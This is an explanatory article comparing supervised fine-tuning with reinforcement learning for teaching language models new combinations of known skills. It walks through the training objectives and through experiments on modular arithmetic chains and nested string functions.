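# Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Struggles with New Combinations of Skills and When Reinforcement Learning Generalises Further

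## Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the composition of skills

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first train the model on a large body of text (pretraining) and then train it further for particular purposes (post-training). Two methods dominate post-training for mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example solutions token by token. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own solutions and receives a reward when the final answer is correct, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely.

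Many reasoning problems require a model to combine several skills, each of which it may already have, with later steps using the results of earlier ones. No training set can contain every combination, so a useful model has to solve combinations that its training data omitted, an ability called compositional generalisation. Researchers have compared SFT and RL on this ability in small artificial tasks, where they control exactly which combinations the training data contain. Models trained with RL have often generalised further than those trained with SFT, but not always.

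### What each method optimises

Write π(token | context) for the probability that the model assigns to a token after a given context. SFT starts from a prompt x and a finished solution y, which a person or another model has written, and minimises

L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Each term is small when the model gives high probability to the next token in the example. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the loss in this form, averaged over a dataset, and lists overfitting, limited generalisation and exposure bias among the method's weaknesses. Exposure bias arises because every term conditions on the example's earlier tokens, so the model gets no practice in continuing from text it generated itself, including text that contains mistakes.

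RL starts from a question q with no worked solution. The model samples a complete solution o, called a rollout, and a checker assigns it a reward r(o), here 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. The objective is the expected reward

J(θ) = E[r(o)], with o sampled from π(· | q),

where θ stands for the model's parameters. The checker has no gradient, so training differentiates the probabilities instead. The gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, and therefore

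∇J = E[r(o) · Σₜ ∇ log π(oₜ | q, o₁ … oₜ₋₁)]

This is the policy gradient, where "policy" is the RL term for the model that produces the actions. The sum inside it is the sum in the SFT loss with the sign reversed. So with a reward of 0 or 1, a plain RL step amounts to an SFT step on the model's own correct solutions.

In practice RL algorithms subtract a baseline from the reward. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged, makes the estimate less noisy and gives poor solutions a negative weight. The reward minus the baseline is the advantage. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), takes its baseline from other attempts at the same question. It samples a group of rollouts (64 per question in that paper) and computes for each one

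Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token of rollout i is then weighted by Aᵢ. GRPO also limits how far a single update can usefully move a token's probability, and penalises drift from a reference model.

DeepSeek scored rollouts with a learned reward model, but the formula is easier to read with a simple right-or-wrong check. If a share p of the group is correct, each correct rollout gets a weight of √((1−p)/p) and each wrong one −√(p/(1−p)). One success among 64 attempts gets about +7.9, while every weight in an evenly split group is +1 or −1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this extra weight on nearly unanimous groups among GRPO's biases. If no rollout is correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This matters for composition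 because all the rollouts may fail on an unseen combination of skills.

### One problem under each method

The function f₁ reverses a string, f₂ adds a z at the end, and f₃ writes the string out twice. The problem is to compute f₃(f₂(f₁(x))) for x = ab. Reversing gives ba, adding z gives baz, and doubling gives bazbaz.

In SFT, the training example is the question plus one written trace (ba, then baz, then bazbaz). Minimising the loss raises the probability of those tokens in that order. The loss is not computed on the wrong attempts the model would have made on its own.

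For RL, the training item is the question plus the string bazbaz, which only the checker uses. Suppose the model samples four rollouts. The first applies the functions in order and ends at bazbaz. The second applies f₃ before f₂ and ends at babaz. The third skips the reversal and ends at abzabz, and the fourth writes bazbaz with no steps. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update makes both correct rollouts more likely, even the one without steps, because the reward depends only on the answer. It also lowers the probability of every token in the rollout that swapped two functions, including its correct first line. Over many questions these errors should mostly average out, because a correct reversal appears more often in rollouts that succeed than in rollouts that fail. The signal is noisy, but unlike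 a single correct trace, it distinguishes orders of operations that work from orders that do not.

Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) falls between SFT and RL. On the same four rollouts, it would discard the two failures and run ordinary SFT on the two successes. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) applied RFT to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the worked solutions and sampled 100 new solutions per training question. They dropped those with wrong answers or calculations, kept one for each distinct list of equations, and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the enlarged set. Accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, but the 33-billion-parameter version gained nothing. The larger model produced more correct solutions per question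 than the smaller one (88.7 against 53.3) but fewer distinct ones (2.78 against 5.25), so it had little new to learn from.

*DeepSeekMath* fits all three methods into one formula, in which the gradient of a solution's log-probability is multiplied by a weight:

| Method | Where the solutions come from | Weight on each solution |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | A fixed dataset | 1 |
| RFT | The fine-tuned model, sampled before training | 1 if correct, 0 if not |
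| GRPO | The current model, sampled afresh as it changes | The advantage, positive or negative, plus a small correction for drift |

DeepSeek also tested the differences between the rows. A variant of RFT that sampled from the current model performed about as well as ordinary RFT early in training and much better later, and GRPO outperformed that variant. Sampling from the current model and using graded weights both seem to help, at least on mathematics benchmarks. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports similar evidence from a task closer to composition. A model pretrained on chains of symbol-rewriting rules improved early under RFT and then stalled, while the same model trained with RL solved held-out problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more samples.

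### Skills, depth and reach

An atomic skill is a single operation that a task does not break down further. In the string example, it is one string function. In the arithmetic puzzles studied in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), it is one use of +, −, × or ÷. A composition applies several atomic skills so that later ones use the results of earlier ones, and its depth is the number of skills nested inside one another. The string problem is a simple chain, so its depth and length are both 3. When a calculation branches, its depth is smaller than its number of operations. For example, (a + b) × (c + d) takes three operations but has depth 2.

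Granularity is the number of atomic operations in one step of a written solution. The trace ba, baz, bazbaz has granularity 1. If a trace goes directly from ab to baz in its first step, that step combines two operations, and a model trained only on such traces gets no examples of f₁ performed alone.

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. If each sample succeeds with probability s, the chance of solving the problem is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ, so a model with a 1% chance per sample has about a 47% chance with 64 samples. Researchers mostly use pass@k to test whether a model can produce a correct solution at all.

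That reach is formally called support, the set of solutions to which a dataset or a model gives non-zero probability. A dataset's support is the solutions it contains. The strict definition is nearly useless for a language model, which gives every string of tokens some tiny probability, so in practice a solution lies outside the model's support when no feasible number of samples produces it. Researchers have long disputed whether RL can extend a model's support. DeepSeek found that RL improved the majority vote among its model's samples but left pass@k unchanged, and interpreted this as RL promoting answers that the model could already produce. But Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that RL can teach new skills by composing old ones. In a blog post on the same work, they add that the pessimistic finding holds only on tasks where the starting model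 already has a decent pass@k, which leaves little room for anything new to show.

### Three different tests

Suppose that training covers chains of two functions drawn from f₁, f₂ and f₃, but leaves out f₁(f₃(x)). "Generalisation" could then mean any of these:

- New inputs: f₂(f₁(x)) on strings that the training data did not contain.
- Unseen composition at a familiar depth: f₁(f₃(x)), where training covered both functions but never in that order.
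- Greater length: f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), one step longer than anything in training.

Park and colleagues complain that evaluations of RL often conflate length generalisation with compositional generalisation. They count any success on problems larger than those in training as length generalisation, and reserve "compositional generalisation" for new combinations at sizes within the training range. The distinction matters because a model may handle longer problems just by repeating a procedure it knows. A model may also fail on long problems even if it combines the steps flawlessly, because errors accumulate. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, with independent errors, it will finish 30 steps correctly about 55% of the time and 100 steps about 13% of the time.

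Size can also mislead because a larger input does not always require more steps. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, separate the number of sequential steps from the size of the input. Inserting an item into a list of thirty is a bigger problem than inserting it into a list of five, but it is still a single step and does not test composition.

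### Earlier work on composition

The question predates large language models. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) trained recurrent networks, then the standard sequence models, on SCAN, a small command language they built in which a phrase such as "jump twice" translates into a sequence of actions. When a random 20% of commands were held out of training, the best network scored 99.8% on them. When networks trained on commands of up to 22 actions were tested on commands of 24 to 48, the best score was 20.8%. In the hardest test, the training data included "jump" only by itself but other verbs in every combination, and the best network got 1.2% of the combined "jump" commands right. Adding 32 different combined "jump" commands to the training data raised accuracy on the rest to 88.4%. Critics argued in *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) that SCAN does not necessarily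 test strong generalisation, and a redesigned network in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) did substantially better on SCAN.

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) studied the question in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on multi-digit multiplication (about 1.8 million examples), logic-grid puzzles and a dynamic-programming problem. Accuracy was nearly perfect within the range of sizes in training but collapsed on deeper or wider problems, even when the training solutions spelled out every intermediate step. The model mostly performed single steps correctly but made mistakes in chaining them. The team suspected the architecture, because it writes one token at a time and lets early mistakes spread. Both studies predate today's reasoning models, which developers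 train with large-scale RL to write a long chain of thought (the intermediate steps before an answer), and neither sets a limit on what current systems can do. Since then, Yuan, Chen and colleagues, among others, have shown that models that also write one token at a time can solve unseen and longer compositions after RL. Dziri's team had used only SFT, so the training signal now seems a more likely cause than the architecture.

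### The claim in two forms

The strong form of the claim is that SFT on worked solutions cannot teach a model to combine known skills in new ways, and that RL on final answers can. Yuan, Chen and colleagues come close to this claim. In their experiments, RL taught models unseen compositions of known string functions and generalised to longer chains, while next-token training on the same data did neither. Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Zipping the Thought*, write that SFT "cannot" split up steps that bundle two operations. The strong claim also circulates as the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes".

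In the conditional version of the claim, the gap between RL and SFT depends on the training problems, what the model can already do and the quality of the example solutions. Even the experiments of Yuan and colleagues fit this version better than they fit the slogan, because their models did not learn to compose when RL used only single functions. A model also needs some early successes for RL to reward. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), RL alone on chains of four string functions stayed below 3% accuracy, while a model first trained with SFT on compositions began RL at about 40% and reached about 50% with half the token budget. *Select and Improve* (2026) found a sharper contrast. RL extended composition from two-part problems to problems of three to five parts if the earlier SFT data included two-part examples, but produced no improvement otherwise, even though the model had the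 individual skills. *Select and Improve* acknowledges a tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose models needed no such examples.

SFT can sometimes teach composition. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), training on one-step programs or on randomly chosen two-step programs left pass@64 on two-step problems between 0 and 2.2%. A hundred two-step examples that did not reduce to anything simpler raised it to between 17% and 25.4%, depending on model size.

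## Arithmetic chains: models taught to take two operations at a time

Whether SFT teaches composition depends partly on the example solutions. Developers often shorten these by fitting more work into each written step, because every token of a long chain of thought takes time and money to generate. In *Zipping the Thought*, Matsutani and colleagues tested how this shortening affects a model's ability to recombine what it has learned. They built an arithmetic task in which they could set the size of the steps in every example, fine-tuned models on steps of one size, and then gave them problems that did not divide evenly into steps of that size. The models failed these problems after SFT, but RL that rewarded only the final answer taught them to finish.

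### The task and its three solution formats

Each problem lists quantities with arbitrary names, such as the numbers of hats, cats and onions, and asks for one of them. The first quantity in the chain is a number from 1 to 4. Each later quantity is the previous one plus, minus or times a small number. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so the model keeps only the remainder after division by 23. Every value stays between 0 and 22 however long the chain gets, and a result of −1 becomes 22.

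The program that generates the problems also adds distractors, which are quantities with a fixed value that don't affect the answer. It then shuffles all the sentences, so the model has to find the chain before calculating. With 676 variable labels, 200 quantity names and random operations, the program can produce far more distinct problems than any training run uses, so a model cannot succeed by memorising questions.

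One problem asks for the number of scarves. It has eight operations and seven distractors, spread over sixteen sentences. In order, the chain starts with 1 whelk. Multiplying by 3 gives the celery, by 4 the cats and by 2 the harps. Subtracting 1 gives the chairs, and multiplying by 2 and then by 3 gives the boots and the onions. Subtracting 1 gives the spruces, and subtracting 4 gives the scarves. The table shows the solution in each of the three formats, without the variable labels that the models also write.

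| Explicit (one operation per step) | Composed (two per step) | Implicit (two per step) |
|---|---|---|
| whelks = 1 | whelks = 1 | whelks = 1 |
| celery = 1 × 3 = 3 | | |
| cats = 3 × 4 = 12 | cats = 1 × 3 × 4 = 12 | cats = 3 × 4 = 12 |
| harps = 12 × 2 = 1 | | |
| chairs = 1 − 1 = 0 | chairs = 12 × 2 − 1 = 0 | chairs = 1 − 1 = 0 |
| boots = 0 × 2 = 0 | | |
| onions = 0 × 3 = 0 | onions = 0 × 2 × 3 = 0 | onions = 0 × 3 = 0 |
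| spruces = 0 − 1 = 22 | | |
| scarves = 22 − 4 = 18 | scarves = 0 − 1 − 4 = 18 | scarves = 22 − 4 = 18 |

The composed format includes every operation but leaves out the intermediate result, so the number of celery never appears. The implicit format also leaves out the first operation of each pair. Its line for the cats begins with a 3 that appears nowhere earlier, so the model has to work out that number without writing anything down. At this granularity, the implicit solution is every second line of the explicit one.

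Matsutani and colleagues also wrote solutions with four and eight operations per step. With eight, the composed solution to the scarves problem does the whole calculation in one line. The implicit version shows only the starting value and 22 − 4 = 18, so the model has to do the first seven operations without writing them out.

### Long chains after supervised fine-tuning

The team fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1 to 8 billion. The training chains had 8, 16 or 24 operations. For the basic comparison of formats, the test chains had 32 to 104 operations in steps of eight, with 336 problems at each length. The models answered with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

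Models trained with SFT on explicit solutions could solve chains much longer than those they were trained on. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored about 94% on chains of 96 operations, four times as long as any in its training data. If errors were independent, that score would require about 99.94% accuracy on each step. Length alone therefore does not make SFT fail on this task.

This looks quite different from the collapse that Dziri and colleagues found when they fine-tuned GPT-3 on multiplication with every intermediate step written out. The structure of the task may explain much of the difference. Each step in an arithmetic chain needs one earlier value, which the model has just written on the previous line. Long multiplication needs many partial products, which the model must retrieve from further back and add together. The two experiments also used different models and training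 data, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

Coarser steps needed more data and more training, probably because there are far more possible steps to learn. All the operands in the printed examples lie between 1 and 4. If that holds throughout, there are 12 possible operations (three signs times four numbers) and 23 possible starting values, which gives 276 explicit steps with one operation, 3,312 composed steps with two, and about 477,000 with four. Six thousand training problems, averaging 16 operations each, contain about 96,000 explicit steps, or roughly 350 examples of each possible one. The same problems written with four operations per step contain only 24,000 steps, which cover at most 5% of the possibilities, so the model has to generalise to the rest.

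Matsutani and colleagues compared one pass through 384,000 problems with 64 passes through 6,000, so the total number of training examples processed was the same. Repetition helped the composed format but harmed the implicit format, where it tended to make models memorise. One plausible reason is that an implicit step hides half the calculation, so with only a few thousand problems it may be easier for the model to store the hidden results than to learn how to compute them.

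### One operation left over

All of these training lengths are multiples of eight, so solutions with two, four or eight operations per step always come out even. The central test removes this convenience. Suppose a model has trained only on steps of two operations and meets a chain of five:

3 + 1 + 4 × 4 × 2 × 3, worked from left to right, modulo 23.

This example uses the first five operations of a chain the team printed. The first pair gives 3 + 1 + 4 = 8. The second gives 8 × 4 × 2 = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18. The last operation, × 3, has no partner, so the correct final step is 18 × 3 = 54, which leaves a remainder of 8. Stopping after the second pair would give 18, and inventing a partner, say − 2, would give 6.

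The layout of the training solutions also makes the last step of an odd chain awkward. Each step in a two-operation solution skips one quantity and names the next, but at the end only one quantity is left, so there is nothing to skip to. The training solutions contain opening lines that state the starting value with no operation, and lines with two operations, but no lines with exactly one.

Matsutani and colleagues tested this on chains of 25 to 104 operations. The models trained on two-operation steps solved chains of even length, including ones much longer than those in training. On odd lengths their accuracy stayed near 4%, about the rate of random guessing among 23 possible values. They could solve chains of 26 operations but rarely chains of 25, even though these need less arithmetic.

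The models trained on the implicit format failed here too, although they could evidently add, subtract and multiply one pair of numbers modulo 23. The written part of an implicit step is a single operation, such as 3 × 4 = 12, so during SFT these models had written thousands of correct single operations and silently carried out another before each one. They seem to have failed because their training included no example in which the right move was to advance by one quantity, and gave them no reason to try it.

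### Reinforcement learning on odd lengths

In the second stage, the team used GRPO to further train the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models, both already fine-tuned on two-operation solutions. The training problems had 9, 11, 13 or 15 operations. The models sampled eight rollouts per question and got a reward only for the correct final answer, so no one showed them a one-operation step.

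It is not entirely clear how much SFT these models had received. Matsutani and colleagues give 384,000 examples in the main text but 24,000 in the appendix on the RL runs. The smaller number is probably right, because it refers specifically to the checkpoints from which RL started. One description of the SFT runs also stops at 384,000 examples, while the captions for the same runs go up to 768,000. The uncertainty about the amount of SFT probably matters little for the main result. Even 24,000 examples would contain each possible two-operation step about 58 times on average, and no number of such examples would include a one-operation step. With less SFT, however, some of the improvement under RL could come from fewer mistakes in ordinary steps.

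After RL, accuracy improved on odd-length chains of 25 to 103 operations, the longest of which is nearly seven times as long as any chain in the RL stage. SFT had already taught the models to handle long chains of even length. RL taught them to deal with the leftover operation, which they could then do at the end of a chain of any length.

The average solution suddenly became longer as the reward began to rise, then shrank again as training converged. Matsutani and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models first split the pairs into single operations and later settled on a shorter mixture, using pairs for most of the chain and a single operation for the remainder. The lengths fit this account, since a chain of 15 operations takes 16 lines if the model writes every operation separately and 9 lines if it uses seven pairs and one single operation.

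As a control, the team ran the same RL on chains of 10, 12 and 14 operations, which divide evenly into pairs. Solution lengths stayed nearly constant throughout. This rules out GRPO temporarily lengthening solutions on this task regardless of the chain, and links the rise and fall in length to the leftover operation. It does not establish that the longer solutions consisted of single operations, since a model could also add useless steps or run past the end of the chain. The solutions printed in the paper come from after training, so they don't show what happened midway. The team writes that the pattern "may indicate" decomposition.

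### How a reward for the answer can change the size of a step

The models began this stage at about 4% accuracy on odd chains, and most of their correct answers were luck. GRPO can't learn from a group with no correct rollout, but such groups are less common here than they would be with open-ended answers. If each rollout has a 1 in 23 chance of being correct, about 30% of groups of eight will contain at least one correct rollout.

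The useful signal comes from rollouts that happen to handle the last operation properly, because those succeed nearly every time. Rewarding lucky guesses does not by itself teach anything that transfers to another question. Suppose 1% of rollouts handle the last operation properly and the rest guess. That 1% would make up about 19% of the correct answers. Training on correct answers would make such rollouts more common, so they would make up a still larger share of the correct answers in the next batch. The experiments on string functions with varied wiring allow an exact formula for this effect.

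For this to work, the models had to write the right kind of ending now and then. They sampled their rollouts at a temperature of 1, that is, in proportion to the probabilities they assign, whereas the tests that gave 4% used greedy decoding, which shows only the most probable solution. A model can therefore fail nearly every odd chain in the test and still sometimes produce the right kind of ending under sampling. The success of RL implies that the models still gave such endings some probability after SFT. The pass@k of the fine-tuned models on odd chains would show how rare these endings were before RL.

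Written steps were also necessary. Matsutani and colleagues ran RL on a baseline that gave only the answer, and it never improved, even though it also earned rewards through lucky guesses. Without written steps, the model has to perform nine or more dependent operations inside the network before it produces a token, and a correct guess contains no intermediate work for training to reinforce. The reward depended only on the answer in both cases, so the difference was whether the model's output contained a procedure that could be consistently right or wrong.

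Models that began with implicit solutions needed fewer RL updates before the reward started to rise than those that began with composed solutions. The team links this to the format, arguing that models trained on composed solutions are more tightly bound to writing operations in pairs. As evidence, they cite the higher average entropy of these models' tokens during RL. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. High entropy would ordinarily suggest a less constrained model, so this evidence is hard to interpret.

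A simpler explanation is the layout of the solutions. In the composed format, a one-operation step looks different from every step in the SFT data, because the model has to write an equals sign where it has always written a second operation. In the implicit format, a one-operation step looks like any other, because the first operation of a pair is never written. To finish an odd chain, the model only has to skip that unwritten calculation and copy the previous result as its first number. This is probably a smaller change to what the model writes, so sampling should find it sooner.

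### What the models wrote after training

Matsutani and colleagues conclude that RL "decomposes" the steps that SFT bundled together. Solutions that the models wrote after RL show what this amounts to. The team printed four, one for each combination of model and format, all for the same chain of 25 operations. Each solution correctly reaches the answer, 12. Each also consists of twelve steps that advance by two quantities, followed by something that deals with the twenty-fifth operation, adding 2 to a running value of 10. The endings are:

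| Model and SFT format | Last step | Operations in the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, composed | 10 + 2 = 12 | One |
| Qwen2.5, implicit | 10 + 2 = 12 | One |
| Llama 3.2, composed | 10 × 1 + 2 = 12 | Two, one of them a dummy |
| Llama 3.2, implicit | 10 + 2 = 12 | One |

The last line of Qwen's composed solution breaks its template. Every earlier line names a quantity, gives it a label and then calculates, but this one adds 2 to the old label without naming a quantity or introducing a new label.

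Llama's composed solution keeps the two-operation format by multiplying 10 by 1, which changes nothing, and then adding 2. This is a clever fix but a strange example of decomposition, because the model separates the addition from the operation it is usually paired with, yet never writes a step with one operation. Since the operands in the examples are small whole numbers, the SFT data may well have included steps that began by multiplying by 1. If so, Llama only had to use a familiar kind of pair in a new place.

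Either ending gives the right answer, so the final-answer reward did not favour one over the other. RL evidently pushes models towards whatever correct solutions they can already write, rather than towards atomic steps as such, so the result depends on their habits from earlier training. In other settings RL has moved models in the opposite direction. After GRPO training on simplifying Boolean circuits (networks of AND, OR and NOT operations), Qwen3-4B produced valid, compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before. In that case the model had already learned the longer procedures, and combining several of their steps helped.

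Even on arithmetic chains, the models went back to taking operations in pairs once they had a way to finish, although the reward did not favour short solutions. This may be because they had practised pairs throughout SFT and performed them reliably, while single steps were new to them. GRPO's penalty for drift may also have favoured keeping as much of the old format as possible.

### Did supervised fine-tuning fail to teach the operation or the step?

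The strong claim that SFT "cannot" split up bundled steps could mean two things. SFT might have taught the models to perform each pair of operations as a single unit, leaving them unable to perform either operation alone. Or the models might still have been able to perform single operations but never learned that a step could consist of just one.

The evidence favours the second reading, at least for this task. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 could already do small sums before they were fine-tuned on it, and the models with implicit solutions wrote a single operation in every step. RL also changed the last step without demonstrations of single operations, which would have been much harder if the models could not already perform them. It is harder to tell whether the models trained on composed solutions compute 8 × 4 × 2 as two successive multiplications or in one go, because the written output is the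 same in both cases.

A direct test would be to ask the fine-tuned models questions with a single operation, or to write the beginning of a one-operation step and let them continue. Another would be to add a small number of odd-length solutions to the SFT data. If a few hundred were enough to fix the problem, the failure would be due to a gap in the examples that SFT could fill with a little more data. This outcome is quite likely, given the earlier finding that a hundred well-chosen two-step programs taught composition. In that case, "cannot" should be read as "does not, from examples that only contain pairs".

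Matsutani and colleagues reasonably reply that nobody can write examples for every gap in realistic domains. Their task has three operations, but mathematics and programming have an enormous number, and the number of combinations grows much faster, so splitting every solution into its smallest parts by hand is impractical. If RL can find the missing steps from the final answer alone, developers do not have to anticipate them.

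They also suggest that examples of f₂(f₁) and f₃(f₂) alone might be enough for RL to recover f₁, f₂ and f₃ and then build f₁(f₃). The experiment does not test this, because the data generator picks operations at random, so the SFT data would have contained every ordered pair of addition, subtraction and multiplication many times. The models faced steps of an unfamiliar size but no unfamiliar pairings. A more recent theoretical account proposes more generally that SFT supplies skills inside whole solutions and RL separates them, but it assumes that the skills are reusable modules, so it cannot establish whether a given model has learned such modules.

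Matsutani and colleagues also present their results as evidence against the pessimistic view that RL cannot extend a model's support, arguing that RL found solutions that were not present in the starting model. Whether that is true depends on which model counts as the start. The solutions are new compared with the fine-tuned model's greedy output, but that model could probably already sample them occasionally, or the reward would have had nothing to select. The original pretrained model, before SFT taught it to work in pairs, would have had no particular difficulty writing one operation per line, so RL may partly have restored an ability that SFT had made improbable.

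### The order of the steps

The explicit solutions that generalised well all go forwards, from the starting value to the answer. Matsutani and colleagues also fine-tuned models on solutions written in two other orders, training on chains of 8 and 16 operations and testing on chains of up to 128.

A backward solution starts from the quantity in the question and substitutes one definition at a time. For the scarves, it begins with scarves = spruces − 4, replaces the spruces to get scarves = onions − 5, and continues until it reaches the whelks, whose value is known. A hierarchical solution divides the chain into blocks, works out a formula for each block, and combines the blocks at the end.

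Models trained on forward or backward solutions generalised to longer chains, although those trained on backward solutions needed more data. Models trained on hierarchical solutions did not, even though the examples again contained all the necessary work. The team's explanation is that a hierarchical solution requires the model to store results from several blocks and retrieve them later, while the other orders carry one running value or expression from each line to the next. This fits the contrast with long multiplication, which also requires retrieval from far back. The team adds that backward and hierarchical solutions need extra algebra because the task is purely sequential, so the ranking might change on problems that branch.

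### How far the result reaches

Matsutani and colleagues list several limits on their findings. They used synthetic arithmetic and ran no extensive, large-scale experiments on real-world data. Their problems are nested chains that don't branch or require a search among possible approaches. They tested generalisation only to longer chains of the same kind, not to new subject matter. All their models were Qwen2.5 or Llama 3 transformers, so other architectures might behave differently.

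The RL evidence is even narrower than the SFT evidence. It comes from two models of about 3 billion parameters and from solutions with two operations per step, which leave at most one operation at the end. Steps of four operations could leave one, two or three, and steps of eight could leave up to seven, so a model would need to learn several different endings and choose among them. RL might still teach them, but each would first have to appear in the sampled solutions.

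## Nested string functions: imitation and reinforcement on the same problems

Matsutani and colleagues used RL on chain lengths that their SFT stage had left out. They did not try more SFT on those lengths, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the new problems. Yuan and colleagues (ICLR 2026) compared RL and RFT on the same problems. They taught a language model 25 string functions one at a time, then trained it on problems that combined two functions, using RL in one run and RFT in another. After RL, the model could often combine functions that it had only practised singly, but after RFT it usually failed.

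### Teaching the functions

The functions are short Python programs that edit text, for example by removing the vowels, sorting the characters or doubling every letter. The team gave them meaningless names such as func_16, so a model cannot guess from the names what they do. Three pairs perform the same operation with different code, which leaves 22 distinct operations.

In the first stage, the team wrote 50,000 problems, each applying one function to a string of 3 to 10 characters, and showed Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the function's code. The model sampled ten solutions to each problem. The team dropped the problems that the model always solved, kept the correct solutions to the rest, deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining 116,000 or so examples. These prompts contained only a function's name and an input, and no later prompt included the code, so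 the model had to memorise what each function does.

The second stage used combinations of functions. One depth-3 problem is func_10(func_14(func_2(x))) with x = htoek. func_2 removes the vowels (htk), func_14 doubles each letter (hhttkk), and func_10 alternates lower and upper case, so the answer is hHtTkK. Joining two strings with a plus sign also counts as a function, so some depth-2 problems join the outputs of two functions instead of feeding one into the other.

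The team split the functions into two groups, trained on combinations from one group and tested on combinations from the other, with 256 test problems at each depth. This is a demanding test of unseen composition because the second stage never used the test functions in any combination.

### RL and RFT on problems of depth 2

The RL and RFT runs both started from the first-stage model and used the same depth-2 problems. In the RL run, the model wrote 16 solutions per question and earned a reward for each correct final string. The RFT run lasted six rounds, each using solutions from the model that the previous round produced. A third run used RL on single functions only.

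| Second-stage training | Accuracy at depth 2 | Accuracy at depth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| RL on depth-2 problems | 64% | 27% |
| RFT on depth-2 problems | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| RL on single functions | Under 25% | Near zero |

RFT did badly even at the depth it trained on, and it barely improved after the first round. RL on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but the model solved almost nothing at depth 3 or beyond. Training on a mixture of single functions and depth-2 problems worked about as well as training on depth-2 problems alone.

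So RL taught composition only when the training problems required it. This is the study's cleanest result, because the RL runs differed only in their training problems. Training on single-function problems probably failed to teach composition because a model that always stops after one function still gets full reward on them, and only a problem with a second function can penalise that habit.

Yuan and colleagues use this result to explain an earlier negative finding. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, used RL to train models on pairs of separate mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but almost always failed on problems that needed both. Yuan's team argues that the models had no incentive to combine the skills, since no training problem had required both. *OMEGA* instead suggests that the skills must be conceptually close and well practised. The two explanations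 could both be right, because mathematical skills have no standard way of fitting together, whereas nested functions always pass a string from the inner function to the outer one. He and colleagues also found that RL on single data-structure operations prepared models poorly for sequences of them.

### How the gains fade with depth

The model trained with RL on depth-2 problems also improved on deeper problems, but the gains shrank as depth increased. Its accuracy was about 15% at depth 4, about 5% at depth 5 and 2% or less at depth 6.

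This decline is steeper than independent errors would produce. A model that got each function right 80% of the time would score 64% at depth 2, as this one did, but it would also score 51% at depth 3 and 33% at depth 5. The decline is probably steeper partly because the strings grow. Doubling every letter turns 10 characters into 20, and appending the reversed string turns 20 into 40. The first stage used inputs of at most 10 characters, so the later functions in a deep problem often act on strings far longer than the model practised on. The values in the arithmetic chains did not grow, which may be why accuracy there held up much better. A low score at depth 5 is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot nest five functions.

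### What kind of mistake each model made

Yuan and colleagues had Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro sort the models' answers to depth-3 problems by type of error. The first-stage model, the model given RFT on depth-2 problems and the model given RL on single functions ignored the nesting altogether in more than half of their failures, for instance by applying one function and answering. In more than a third, they misread how the functions fitted together.

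The model given RL on depth-2 problems never ignored the nesting. It solved 28.1% of the problems, and its most common failure, at 55%, was now a mistake inside a single function. The team counted such a mistake only if the model had handled the nesting correctly, which the other models rarely did, so the 55% does not mean that RL made the model worse at single functions.

Transcripts for the htoek problem show the difference. A model trained with RFT applied one function and answered hToEk. The model trained with RL on single functions removed the vowels and alternated the case but left out the doubling, which gave hTk. The model trained with RL on depth-2 problems first applied func_14 to the original string, then went back and started again from htk.

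The first stage may have caused much of the problem. Every example in it applied one function and then gave the answer, so the model learned to stop after one function as well as what each function does. The models in the arithmetic experiment similarly learned to work in pairs. In both cases SFT taught useful skills together with a fixed layout, and RL changed that layout by training on problems that did not fit it.

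### Why two methods that learn from the same model's answers diverge

RL and RFT both reward correct answers that the model wrote itself, with no demonstrations. Yet several things differed between the two runs:

| | RL | RFT |
|---|---|---|
| New solutions from the updated model | After every update | Once per round, for six rounds |
| Wrong solutions | Training makes them less likely | The team discards them |
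| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.00002 |
| Batch | 16 questions | 128 examples |

The algorithm also differed slightly from standard GRPO. The study's main text names GRPO, but according to the appendix, the team used DAPO, a later variant, and dropped questions whose 16 solutions were all right or all wrong.

Both methods use the same starting model, problems and answer check. They differ in fresh sampling, the treatment of failures, and the size and number of updates, so the experiment does not show how much each difference contributes. DeepSeek's earlier tests suggest that fresh sampling accounts for some of the gap, since RFT improved when it sampled from the current model.

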